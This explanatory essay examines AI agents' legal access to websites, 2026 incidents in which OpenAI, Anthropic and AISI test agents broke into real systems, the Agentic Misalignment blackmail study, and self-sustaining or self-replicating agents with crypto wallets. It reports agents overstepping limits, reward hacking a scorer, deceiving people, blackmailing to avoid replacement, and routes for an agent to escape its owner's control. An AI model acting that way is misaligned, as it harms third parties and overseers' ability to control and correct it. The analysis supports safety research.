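Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent. A customer can log in to Amazon in Comet and tell the agent to buy a kettle. The agent then has the customer's permission but not Amazon's, and Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that Perplexity agreed to pause such shopping in 2024 and later resumed it by disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser.

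Amazon said Perplexity's shopping agent was a security risk. Perplexity replied that Amazon objected because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising", according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon could have both reasons, and a website's refusal to allow an agent doesn't prove that the agent is dangerous.

The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon had to show, among other things, that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation. In March 2026 a federal judge found strong evidence of this. According to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*, the judge reasoned that Perplexity had used Comet to enter customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation.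 The judge issued a preliminary injunction, which barred the agent from Amazon while the case continued.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the injunction, partly because of how Comet works. According to the opinion, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), the agent sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. OpenClaw's gateway and model exchange text in much the same way. With Comet, the user's own browser contacts Amazon, so the court held that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) suggests that this may give AI developers some protection.

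The ruling means that Amazon is unlikely to win by accusing Perplexity of hacking, but it doesn't make a customer's permission binding on Amazon. It also may not cover every agent. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court was answering a new question on the facts before it, which included a user directing the agent. The opinion says that the agent "cannot operate wholly independently". An agent that starts on a schedule and orders something its user never mentioned would be a harder case. An agent that contacts Amazon from a company's servers might be, too.

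MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left its decision in place on 10 September. Amazon then turned to contract law and technical blocks. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint, which also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers.

The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon's store saw a message that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating the Conditions of Use they had accepted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's objections that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at the launch that Muse keeps passwords in secure storage and can use them without seeing them. That may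 protect passwords, but it doesn't let Amazon choose whether to deal with the agent.

On 1 December 2026, a federal judge dismissed parts of Amazon's amended suit against Perplexity but allowed the claims about Perplexity's agent on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). These claims could succeed if Amazon proves the facts it alleges, which it hasn't yet had to do.

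An agent with its owner's permission can therefore log in to her Amazon account, but Amazon can still try to detect and block it. The owner could also lose her account if she breaks the conditions she accepted.

### Having a tool and using it unprompted

Neither *OSWorld 2.0* nor the AI Village tests whether an agent would start a project by itself, because XLANG Lab writes OSWorld's tasks and AI Digest chooses the Village's goals and hours. Once an agent has a task, though, it takes many steps that nobody individually requested. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per OSWorld instruction.

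Agents routinely act without prompting within a task, but in *Agents of Chaos* they rarely did so between tasks. To carry on between tasks, an agent needs something that starts it again, a record of what it was doing, and instructions broad enough to cover the next step. OpenClaw provides a timer to start the agent and files to hold the record. An owner can provide the instructions in a short checklist, as the Columbia researchers did for their agents on Moltbook.

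Better models may start writing such plans without being told to. *OSWorld 2.0* scores would not measure this, because a model can get much better at filing expenses without becoming any more likely to file them unasked. To test it directly, researchers could give an agent working tools, a reliable timer and no goal, and record what it does over several weeks.

An agent's lack of initiative is a weak safeguard because an owner can remove it by adding one line to HEARTBEAT.md. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied could also edit that file themselves.

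## Do agents pursue ends that their owners did not give them?

An owner may object to some of the steps her agent takes during a task. Suppose her new kettle breaks, she tells her agent to get a refund, and the agent hacks into the shop's computer and approves the refund itself.

There are three possible explanations. The owner may have asked for the break-in, perhaps by telling the agent to do whatever it took. The agent may have overreached by using forbidden means to reach the goal she had set. Or it may have had an aim of its own, such as collecting access to other people's computers, and the refund merely gave it an opportunity.

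The shop suffers the same break-in in every case, but the remedy differs. An owner can withdraw a bad instruction, or reduce overreach by setting clearer limits and giving the agent a task it can finish. Neither remedy would help much against an agent with its own aim, because the agent would pursue that aim again in its next task.

### Telling the explanations apart

A complete record of an agent's instructions shows whether its owner asked for an act. The record has to include the web pages, emails and messages from other agents that the agent read, since someone other than the owner may have planted the instruction there.

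Overreach is harder to distinguish from an aim of the agent's own. To tell them apart, investigators can rerun the task with one thing changed. If the agent breaks into the shop only when the refund form doesn't work, it was probably overreaching. If it also breaks in after the refund has arrived, or passes up the refund to keep its access, overreach is a poor explanation. Similar break-ins during unrelated tasks, such as booking a dentist appointment, would also suggest a separate aim.

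Investigators can also read the model's chain of thought, the working text it produces before it acts. This text often includes an explicit plan, but it can be incomplete, so the absence of a motive there is weak evidence that the model had none.

The Decoder reports that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wants investigators to find out after an incident, among other things, whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. The last question matters because a developer can accidentally reward overreach until it becomes a habit.

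### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into its servers during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI owned the agents and supplied their models.

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must attack a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", secret data that proves it got in. OpenAI allowed the agents to attack their assigned targets and to install software through an internal service, but they were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with each other. They were instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

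The agents got onto the internet on 8 July and began leaving messages for each other on the internal service. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' records on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without its usual filters against hacking.

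Much of the trouble began with impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks (22%), and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them. Agents that couldn't find a solution looked for a way to cheat, and within hours had worked out how to produce the correct flags without breaking into anything.

The agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flags, so they set out to fool the scorer rather than simply submit the flags. They searched Hugging Face partly for information about how the scorer worked.

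Hundreds of agents broke into another company's servers to get around a check that OpenAI had not set up. METR points out that the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks.

### What the Hugging Face agents were after

OpenAI describes the episode as "reward hacking", in which a model gets a good score without doing the task as intended. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online. Fortune (2026) gives the same motive and quotes a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

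METR thinks the agents were more interested in how they were being scored. It examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and had an AI model sort their stated reasons, of which an agent could have several. 97 agents wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. When the model picked one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

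These numbers are rough. METR didn't have time to check the sorting in detail, and it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for its analysis, which had also powered some of the attackers. METR found that Sol's analysis often favored the agent whose records it was reading, and could not rule out that Sol had lied. OpenAI also chose which dates METR could investigate, and it could remove confidential details from the published report.

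Both accounts describe agents overreaching. OpenAI hadn't asked for the attack, and METR found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Others noted that the attack was outside their instructions but continued because their tasks were impossible and other agents were doing it.

Ethical objections occasionally changed what agents did. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it thought the email would be manipulative. But no agent alerted a person, and METR's search found at most six that had considered doing so.

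Some agents also ran risky experiments that had little to do with their own tasks. The experiments would probably make these agents fail but could give the others information. The others urged one agent to end its run early for such an experiment, although it still had a very large budget for further work. It agreed, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

The best evidence in this case of an end that OpenAI had not assigned is that an agent gave up its own task to help with another agent's. This differs from ordinary overreach, in which an agent goes too far in pursuing its own task. OpenAI had also meant to keep these agents apart.

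But there are less dramatic explanations. The agents that volunteered often believed that seeing the flag had already spoiled their chances. Other agents also pressed them to volunteer, so some were following instructions from those agents rather than from their owner. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official tool. It later found that they had sometimes cooperated through improvised channels during training, and that the training had reinforced this.

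OpenAI had also rewarded overreach in training. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website had no setting for it. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs for the research model.

After the incident, OpenAI repeated the test with the software and standing instructions it uses for ChatGPT. In some comparisons, the tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. This drop is hard to reconcile with a fixed desire to break into computers, though a model could behave better because the new setup looked more closely supervised.

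### Anthropic's three organisations

After OpenAI went public, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

Anthropic had told the models to find a flag by breaking into another machine on a simulated network. It had also told them in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did have it, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that hosted the tests. So the owner had ordered a break-in and misinformed the models about what they could reach.

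Three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company's systems were real, but it did not stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Early on it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computer's calendar showed the year 2026.
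- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

At one point Mythos 5 tried to obtain money as a step towards finding the flag that Anthropic had told it to find. It needed an account to upload the code, and it wanted the money for a phone number so that it could register. Without that context, an agent trying to raise money looks like an agent with plans of its own.

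Anthropic says it saw "no evidence" of a model pursuing its own goal. The company has an interest in this conclusion, and it was still discussing an outside review with METR when it published its account. But the conclusion fits the events in that account, because the model stayed focused on the flag in every run. Opus 4.7 is the clearest case of overreach, since it continued after recognising that the target was real.

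Anthropic also cautiously suggests that newer models may respond better to such signs. Three incidents with different tasks are weak evidence for that, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had much worse results with Mythos 5.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

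AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs. These failures weren't all independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

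The agents at Hugging Face had mostly tried to deceive automated checks, while this one tried to deceive people. That makes it more dangerous but doesn't show that it had a separate aim, since AISI believes it lied to complete the challenge it was assigned.

Impossible tasks only partly explain this behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules, but in others the agent had everything it needed and still broke them. AISI also can't say exactly when the agents recognised that they were dealing with real people, so some may have made the same mistake as Claude did in Anthropic's tests.

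### Did a known owner help?

Each of these agents belonged to an identifiable organisation with a reputation to lose. Their victims had a better chance of redress than the programmer whom the agent MJ Rathbun attacked in a blog post, because he didn't know who owned that agent. But the agents still caused harm, and it often took a long time to trace.

| Incident | Owner | What the owner had allowed | When the owner traced the act | When those affected heard |
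|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | OpenAI | Attacks on assigned test software, with no internet access | 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began | 20 July |
| Three organisations, from April | Anthropic | A break-in on a simulated network, with no internet access according to the prompt | 24 July, about three months after the earliest incident | Anthropic contacted them on 27 July but had not reached one by 30 July |
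| GitHub users and others, 25–28 July | AISI | A hacking challenge, with internet access for downloading tools | 28 July, within three days or so | Before AISI published its account on 4 August |

Hugging Face locked the agents out and reported the attack to the police before it learned whose agents they were. It knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data, without knowing that its agents had carried out the attack.

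The accounts the agents used would not have led Hugging Face to OpenAI, because they belonged to strangers whose credentials the agents had found on the internet. OpenAI made the connection after an alert on 19 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. The two companies compared their findings and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack.

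OpenAI could have intervened much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert and traced it to an ExploitGym run, but decided they didn't need to stop it. On 4 July, agents overloaded the internal service. OpenAI took it offline, fixed some of the faults and restarted the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

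Anthropic's delay is in some ways more troubling. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic found them only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. If Anthropic had not searched its records, the owner's name would have been useless, because nobody knew there was anything to ask about.

Knowing who owned the agents did help afterwards. OpenAI shut down the research model, and all three owners could examine what their agents had done and tell the people affected. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That settled at least one of the three explanations, which would have been much harder if nobody had come forward.

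### Blackmail in a made-up company

In the 2026 incidents, investigators had to work out the agents' motives afterwards. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) instead tested how agents behaved in invented situations where they might have a reason to act against their owners.

In the best-known scenario, an agent manages email for a fictional company. It reads that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and that he is having an affair. The researchers tested 16 models from several developers. In one version, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and several competing models did so in about 80%.

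The researchers then varied the agent's possible motives. In some versions, the company's plans conflicted with the goal it had given the agent. In others, the plans did not conflict with the goal, but the company still intended to replace the agent with a new model. When the researchers removed both the conflict and the threat of replacement, the blackmail stopped.

The versions with only a threat of replacement are the most relevant to whether agents have their own ends. The new model would pursue the same goal, so the agent's work would continue without it, but many models still resorted to blackmail. An agent that cares only about its assigned task has no obvious reason to do that.

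The setting was highly artificial. The agent learned of its replacement and the affair within a few emails, and had few good ways to object. The setup resembles a familiar thriller plot, so a model trained on many stories may simply have continued it.

Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in 6.5% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was a test. This suggests that it wasn't just playing along with the researchers. It may still have been continuing a story, though, because characters in a story also treat events as real.

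In a later study of ten models (2025), Francesca Gomez gave agents a way to report their concerns that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. This reduced the average rate of blackmail from about 39% to about 1%. The result is encouraging for people who run such agents, but it is weaker evidence about the agents' motives, because a pause would satisfy both an agent that wanted to protect its task and one that wanted to avoid replacement.

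Some of the Hugging Face agents ended or crashed their own runs to help others, even though they had an opportunity to act on any strong general aim to keep running. This doesn't refute the 2025 results, because the models and the stakes were different, but it suggests that the setting strongly affects whether a model acts to preserve itself.

### Whose goals are they?

Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, who write about AI and the law, claim that AI agents already have goals different from their owners'. The agents at Hugging Face had a goal, if a goal is whatever an agent keeps working towards when one approach after another fails.

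That goal also differed from OpenAI's. OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could exploit a particular flaw, while the agents worked for days to get a pass mark. A faked pass would have satisfied the agents' goal and made the test useless to OpenAI.

The usual reply is that agents carry out tasks and play characters that humans have written. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and two colleagues similarly argued that a chatbot that appears to want to survive is playing a kind of character common in its training data. People also wrote the ExploitGym tasks, decided what counts as a pass and trained the models to seek one. On Moltbook, "Contrarian" disagreed more than the other agents because its file contained instructions to do so.

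The reply is convincing about where the goals come from, but a goal can come from people and still conflict with what they want. An insurance company that pays its sales staff by the number of policies they sell may find that they have sold travel insurance to people who never travel. The company created the incentive, but it didn't want those sales. Similarly, Shanahan and his colleagues argue that an agent that only role-plays self-preservation can do real damage if it can send email.

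For most owners, the more useful distinction is between goals from their instructions and tendencies from training. OpenAI trained the models it was testing, so it could look for the cause in its training runs. Someone who installs OpenClaw at home gets whatever tendencies the provider's training produced. She can discourage some of them by rewriting SOUL.md, but she can't remove them from the model.

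An aim that recurs in unrelated tasks and continues after each task is finished would be stronger evidence that an agent has ends of its own. None of the three owners reports such a case, although METR's investigation did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI found some similar behaviour in unrelated training exercises, including one with a spreadsheet and another that needed a protein database. In both, the agents looked for forbidden ways to get a file they needed, but they were still pursuing the task that OpenAI had assigned.

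Such behaviour can outlast the agents that began it. On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the internal service. No single agent had kept the project going.

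## Could an agent keep running without an owner?

Once OpenAI traced the agents that broke into Hugging Face, it could stop them because it was running them. An agent that rented its own computer with money it had earned would be harder to stop, because it would have no owner whose payments a bank could cut off.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define such an agent as a persistent AI system that can keep itself running by acquiring and spending resources, and that can plan, decide and act online without continuing human involvement. It has four properties:

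- Operational independence: it can use tools and carry out tasks with nobody supervising it in real time.
- Resource autonomy: it can obtain and spend enough money or computing credit to keep going without a fixed sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move or copy itself to other computers, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it can change its behaviour or tools when conditions change.

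A self-sovereign agent doesn't need goals of its own. Qu and colleagues consider only agents that keep pursuing a goal their developer set, such as making money.

They also describe four levels on the way to full independence, each of which removes some of the agent's dependence on other people.

| Level | What the agent can do | What it still depends on | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work through long tasks with tools | An owner who supplies its accounts, computer and money | The owner ends the program or revokes its credentials |
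| 2 | Earn enough to cover its costs, and pay them itself | One hosting company, or an account tied to someone's identity | The host shuts down its machine, however much money it has |
| 3 | Start copies of itself on other machines | Hosts that accept it, and a way of earning that keeps working | Hosts remove copies faster than it can start new ones |
| 4 | Change its methods and code when websites or markets change | Sellers of computing power and model access, and paying customers | Many companies refuse to deal with it |

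An ordinary OpenClaw agent is at Level 1. Qu and colleagues describe a Level 4 agent as free from the control of any single organisation. Such an agent could change suppliers, but it would still have to buy computing power and sell something.

Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. They consider one possible in the near term because the parts already exist, including digital wallets, rented servers and agents that earn some money. But those parts must also keep working together. If each of the four properties held in 90% of weeks, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 66% of weeks.

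### Breaking even

To reach Level 2, an agent has to earn at least as much as it spends. Qu and colleagues write the condition as:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + hosting + transactions + retries

The agent's costs are inference (running the model), tools (outside services that charge for use), hosting (a rented computer and its storage), transactions (payment fees), and retries (money wasted on failed attempts).

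Qu and colleagues quote two figures that give a rough idea of the margin. One agent earned about $200 in a week by writing and publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. Separately, the AI company MiniMax reports that its M2.5 model can cost as little as about $1 an hour to run. At that price, running an agent for a full week would cost about $168, leaving about $32 of the $200 for everything else.

The two figures come from different systems, so combining them doesn't give any real agent's profit. The $200 comes from a LinkedIn post by the person who built the blogging agent, and it covers only one week. The income works out to about ten cents a post, and a website could end it by treating 2,000 automated posts as spam. If the hourly cost rose to $1.20, the agent would lose money even before paying for hosting.

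An agent could save money by running less. Running eight hours a day at $1 an hour would cost $56 a week, leaving $144 if its income stayed the same. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be profitable in only one narrow kind of work, or only some of the time.

The condition also uses expected revenue, and an agent can run out of money even if its average revenue exceeds its costs. Suppose an agent has costs of $168 a week and earns $400 in half of all weeks, at random, and nothing in the others. It earns $200 a week on average, so it meets the condition. But if it starts with $300, it has a one in four chance of earning nothing in its first two weeks and being unable to pay its costs. An owner would top up the account, but an agent without an owner needs savings to cover bad weeks.

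### Finding paid work

Qu and colleagues admit that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long. They cite the Remote Labor Index, on which the best agent in 2025 completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects that came from freelancers on Upwork. The median project cost $200 and took a person 11.5 hours. The projects include architecture, video, data analysis and web apps, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good.

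The scores have risen quickly. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in mid-2026, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Models released since then may do better.

This is a large change for an agent that has to cover its own costs. Suppose it takes on $200 projects and is paid only for acceptable work. At a success rate of 2.5%, it would earn an average of $5 per project and would have to attempt 34 a week to cover $168 in costs. At 16.1%, it would earn about $32 per project and need only six. The agent's actual prospects are worse than this, because Fable 5 is not the model that costs $1 an hour, and its successes may be mostly on the cheaper projects.

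It would also disappoint five clients out of six. A freelancer with that record would soon have trouble finding new clients. The index doesn't measure this difficulty because the agent receives each project with all the necessary files. Scale Labs left out projects that require direct contact with the client, so the agent never has to agree a price or deal with a complaint. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, make a similar point about the index and two other tests. They expect agents with better scores to be more useful, but consider the tasks too self-contained to show that an agent could do a whole job.

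The index is also a poor measure of profit. It shows how much money a client would save by using an agent, and counts a failed project as zero savings. But an agent that spends $20 on a failed project loses $20, and without an owner, it has to cover that loss from its successful projects.

### What a wallet changes

An agent that finds work still has to receive and spend the money. Freelance websites and banks usually require a person to prove their identity first, but an agent can use a cryptocurrency wallet with only the wallet's key, a long secret number.

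Some developers have built ways for agents to buy services directly from a wallet. One is x402, a payment protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase started. It uses a web status code, 402, that means "Payment Required". Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe how it works:

1. The agent asks a website for something that costs money, such as a set of data.
2. The website replies with code 402 and payment instructions that software can read.
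3. The agent pays from its wallet.
4. The agent repeats its request and receives the data.

The agent doesn't need to open an account first, so it avoids the kind of registration that Ash failed to complete when it tried to get a mailbox. But this works only with sellers that support x402. Mao and colleagues found that in early 2026 the protocol had some early users but was not yet a standard. They considered a competing protocol, from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo, more mature.

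A wallet does not make an agent autonomous, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field. Companies that sell wallets for agents often claim that it does, because the agent can then earn, spend and "survive" on its own. The survey distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. A system has intelligence autonomy if it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules. It has execution autonomy if other people can't easily tamper with it, censor it or shut it down.

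A wallet doesn't make the model more capable, and whoever runs the servers can still switch them off. Allen and colleagues conclude that a wallet provides automation, so the agent can pay without asking a person to approve each purchase. An ordinary bank or card company can offer the same thing.

A cryptocurrency wallet can weaken an owner's control over an agent. An owner can cancel a card that her agent pays with, but if the agent pays from a wallet and she doesn't have the key, she can't stop the payments without stopping the agent.

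Marino and Juels (2025) stress this danger in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*. Payments go from the wallet to the recipient without passing through a bank, so generally nobody can freeze the wallet or reverse a payment. Ari Juels also helped write the survey by Allen and colleagues, and the two arguments are compatible, because an agent's computer may be easy to unplug even if its wallet is impossible to freeze.

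Companies can sometimes stop an agent from using its cryptocurrency. With a custodial wallet, a company keeps the key and can refuse to use it. Exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money can also refuse a customer. The x402 protocol uses stablecoins, cryptocurrencies that track the value of a currency such as the dollar, and some issuers can freeze their coins. Marino and Juels point out that an agent could look for companies with weaker checks, so these controls work better against some agents than others.

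Irreversible payments are also dangerous for the agent. Marino and Juels describe an OpenClaw agent named Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker got another agent, AIxbt, to send away about $100,000. After a loss like that, an agent that relied on its own savings to pay for its server could lose the server the same day.

### Automaton, Spore.fun and Truth Terminal

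Several developers have tried to build agents that support themselves. Conway Research makes the most ambitious claims for its program *Automaton*, which appeared in February 2026 and is described in its documentation as "the first AI that can earn its own existence, replicate, and evolve".

A person starts an automaton and gives it a name and a first instruction, and the software creates a wallet for it. The automaton then runs in a loop much like OpenClaw's, without waiting for further instructions. When its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and runs less often, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. According to the documentation, a successful automaton can also pay to start a copy of itself with its own wallet and first instruction.

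Each automaton has rules that forbid it to harm or deceive anyone, even if it would otherwise run out of money. The software is supposed to prevent the agent from editing these rules, but the model may still fail to follow them. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to maximise its income may find spam or fraud more profitable than honest work.

According to the documentation, an automaton needs no human operator, but people keep a lot of control over it. The creator writes the first instruction, can add money to the wallet, and has the right to inspect every change the agent makes to itself. The agents run on Conway Cloud, a service created by Sigil Wen, who has bought servers for it. Most of the models on offer are proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A profitable automaton would therefore be at Level 2. Copies wouldn't raise it to Level 3 if they all ran on Conway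 Cloud, because Wen could shut them down together.

It is also doubtful that many automatons were profitable. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview, reports Wen's claim that thousands of them were running, which he based on how often they checked GitHub for updates. That doesn't show whether they earned anything. He was also loading $1,000 of server credit at a time, which the agents used up within minutes, and had reached the limit on his personal credit cards.

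Wen was vague about how the agents made money. He said the successful ones, like human traders, had no reason to advertise their methods. That may be true, but it leaves outsiders unable to check whether the agents made money. The interview does establish that a person was paying for at least some of the agents' computing.

Spore.fun, which launched in 2024, gives its agents more protection from their creators. The agents have wallets and social media accounts, issue their own cryptocurrency tokens to raise money, and create successor agents. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) explains that the agents run in trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a computer's processor. An agent's key can be created and kept inside the sealed area, so even the person who launched the agent can't copy the key.

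Hu and Fangting go further and claim that nobody involved can stop such an agent, which seems too strong. The seal prevents a computer's operator from reading the key, but the operator can still switch the computer off. The agent would then need another machine and some way to restart there with its money and memory. A social media company can also close the account through which the agent promotes its tokens.

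Those tokens don't provide a secure income either. Qu and colleagues note that most agents of this kind depend on issuing meme coins, cryptocurrencies that people buy mainly because of jokes and publicity. Some of Spore.fun's agents died out under market pressure, and neither Qu and colleagues nor Hu and Fangting give figures for what the project's agents earned after costs.

Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account, became famous for the money in its wallet. According to Marino and Juels, the wallet it received contained a meme coin called GOAT, and promotion raised the value of the coins to more than $1 million.

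That figure is the market value of a gift, and much of it could disappear if the agent tried to sell everything at once. The story of an AI millionaire also attracted buyers, and the hundredth such agent would probably attract fewer. The value of a wallet doesn't show who controls it. If the person who set it up kept a copy of the key, they could empty it at any time.

None of these projects has provided verified evidence of an agent that covered its own costs for a sustained period. Marino and Juels mention one agent that looked for income although it wasn't designed to support itself. Researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, were developing the agent when they found that it had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning coins by doing calculations. The agent did this on its own initiative, but Alibaba was presumably still paying for the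 computer.

### Running as many copies

An agent at Level 3 can survive the loss of one computer because it has copies elsewhere. Qu and colleagues argue that this becomes practical when the agent starts new copies faster than people can remove them. If hosting companies removed five copies a day and the agent started six, it would gain one copy a day.

This comparison works only if each removal is a separate event. If every copy uses the same model provider, the provider can stop all of them by closing one account. A shared wallet is also a central point of control, as Qu and colleagues recognise. In the two alternatives they describe, each copy has either a fully independent wallet or a private wallet from which it sends part of any surplus to its creator.

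Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the creator to appear first. That is plausible, since someone who builds a profitable agent will usually want the profit. If they are right, the first agents to support themselves would probably still have someone collecting their income, whom a victim or the police could try to find.

An agent could avoid paying for computers by breaking into them. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, discusses a study of an AI "worm", a program that spreads by copying itself to other machines. In the study, a full attack succeeded about 37% of the time. Such an agent wouldn't have to break even, but the people whose computers it used would have a strong reason to remove it.

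Developers also test models for individual skills that an agent would need to copy itself. Marino and Juels mention tests of whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet, for example. Passing such a test is a useful warning, but setting up a wallet is a small part of what the agent would have to do. It would also have to fund the wallet, find a host that accepted it, restart there correctly and repeat all this after the host noticed it.

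### When the owner dies

An agent can also lose its owner without anyone planning it. Suppose a woman who lives alone has an OpenClaw agent on her home computer, and she dies. The heartbeat would still wake the agent every half hour, and it might keep answering her email. This would probably last until her bank cancelled the card that paid for the model, or a relative switched off the computer.

Hu and Fangting consider agents that would not stop so easily because they earn their own money and run on blockchains, shared records that many independent computers maintain. Such an agent could lose its owner if she died or lost her key, or if the organisation that owned it fell apart. The blockchain would not record the change, and the agent would keep trading. If it ran out of money, it would freeze until somebody sent it more, perhaps decades later.

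Agents that keep running without an owner have been called "feral", after domestic animals that have gone wild. An owner notices when an agent starts behaving badly and can correct it. Without an owner, the agent's behaviour could drift towards whatever brings in money, and a victim would have nobody to sue.

Hu and Fangting's paper is a work of speculative design and does not document a real feral agent. It describes an imagined technical standard from 2035 that requires every agent on the Ethereum blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. An existing Ethereum proposal already lets people leave digital tokens to an heir, but an agent, unlike a token, can keep making deals while the owner's estate is being settled.

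Hu and Fangting then look for ways to defeat their own standard. If an agent passes to an heir when its owner dies, a thief can fake the owner's death, and an impatient heir has a reason to kill the owner. The standard could require more witnesses and waiting periods, but these would bring back the registrars and courts that blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary. In the last stage of the story, an agent invents a human being, hires people to pass the identity checks in that person's name, and makes the invented person its heir, so that its legal owner is then someone who doesn't exist.

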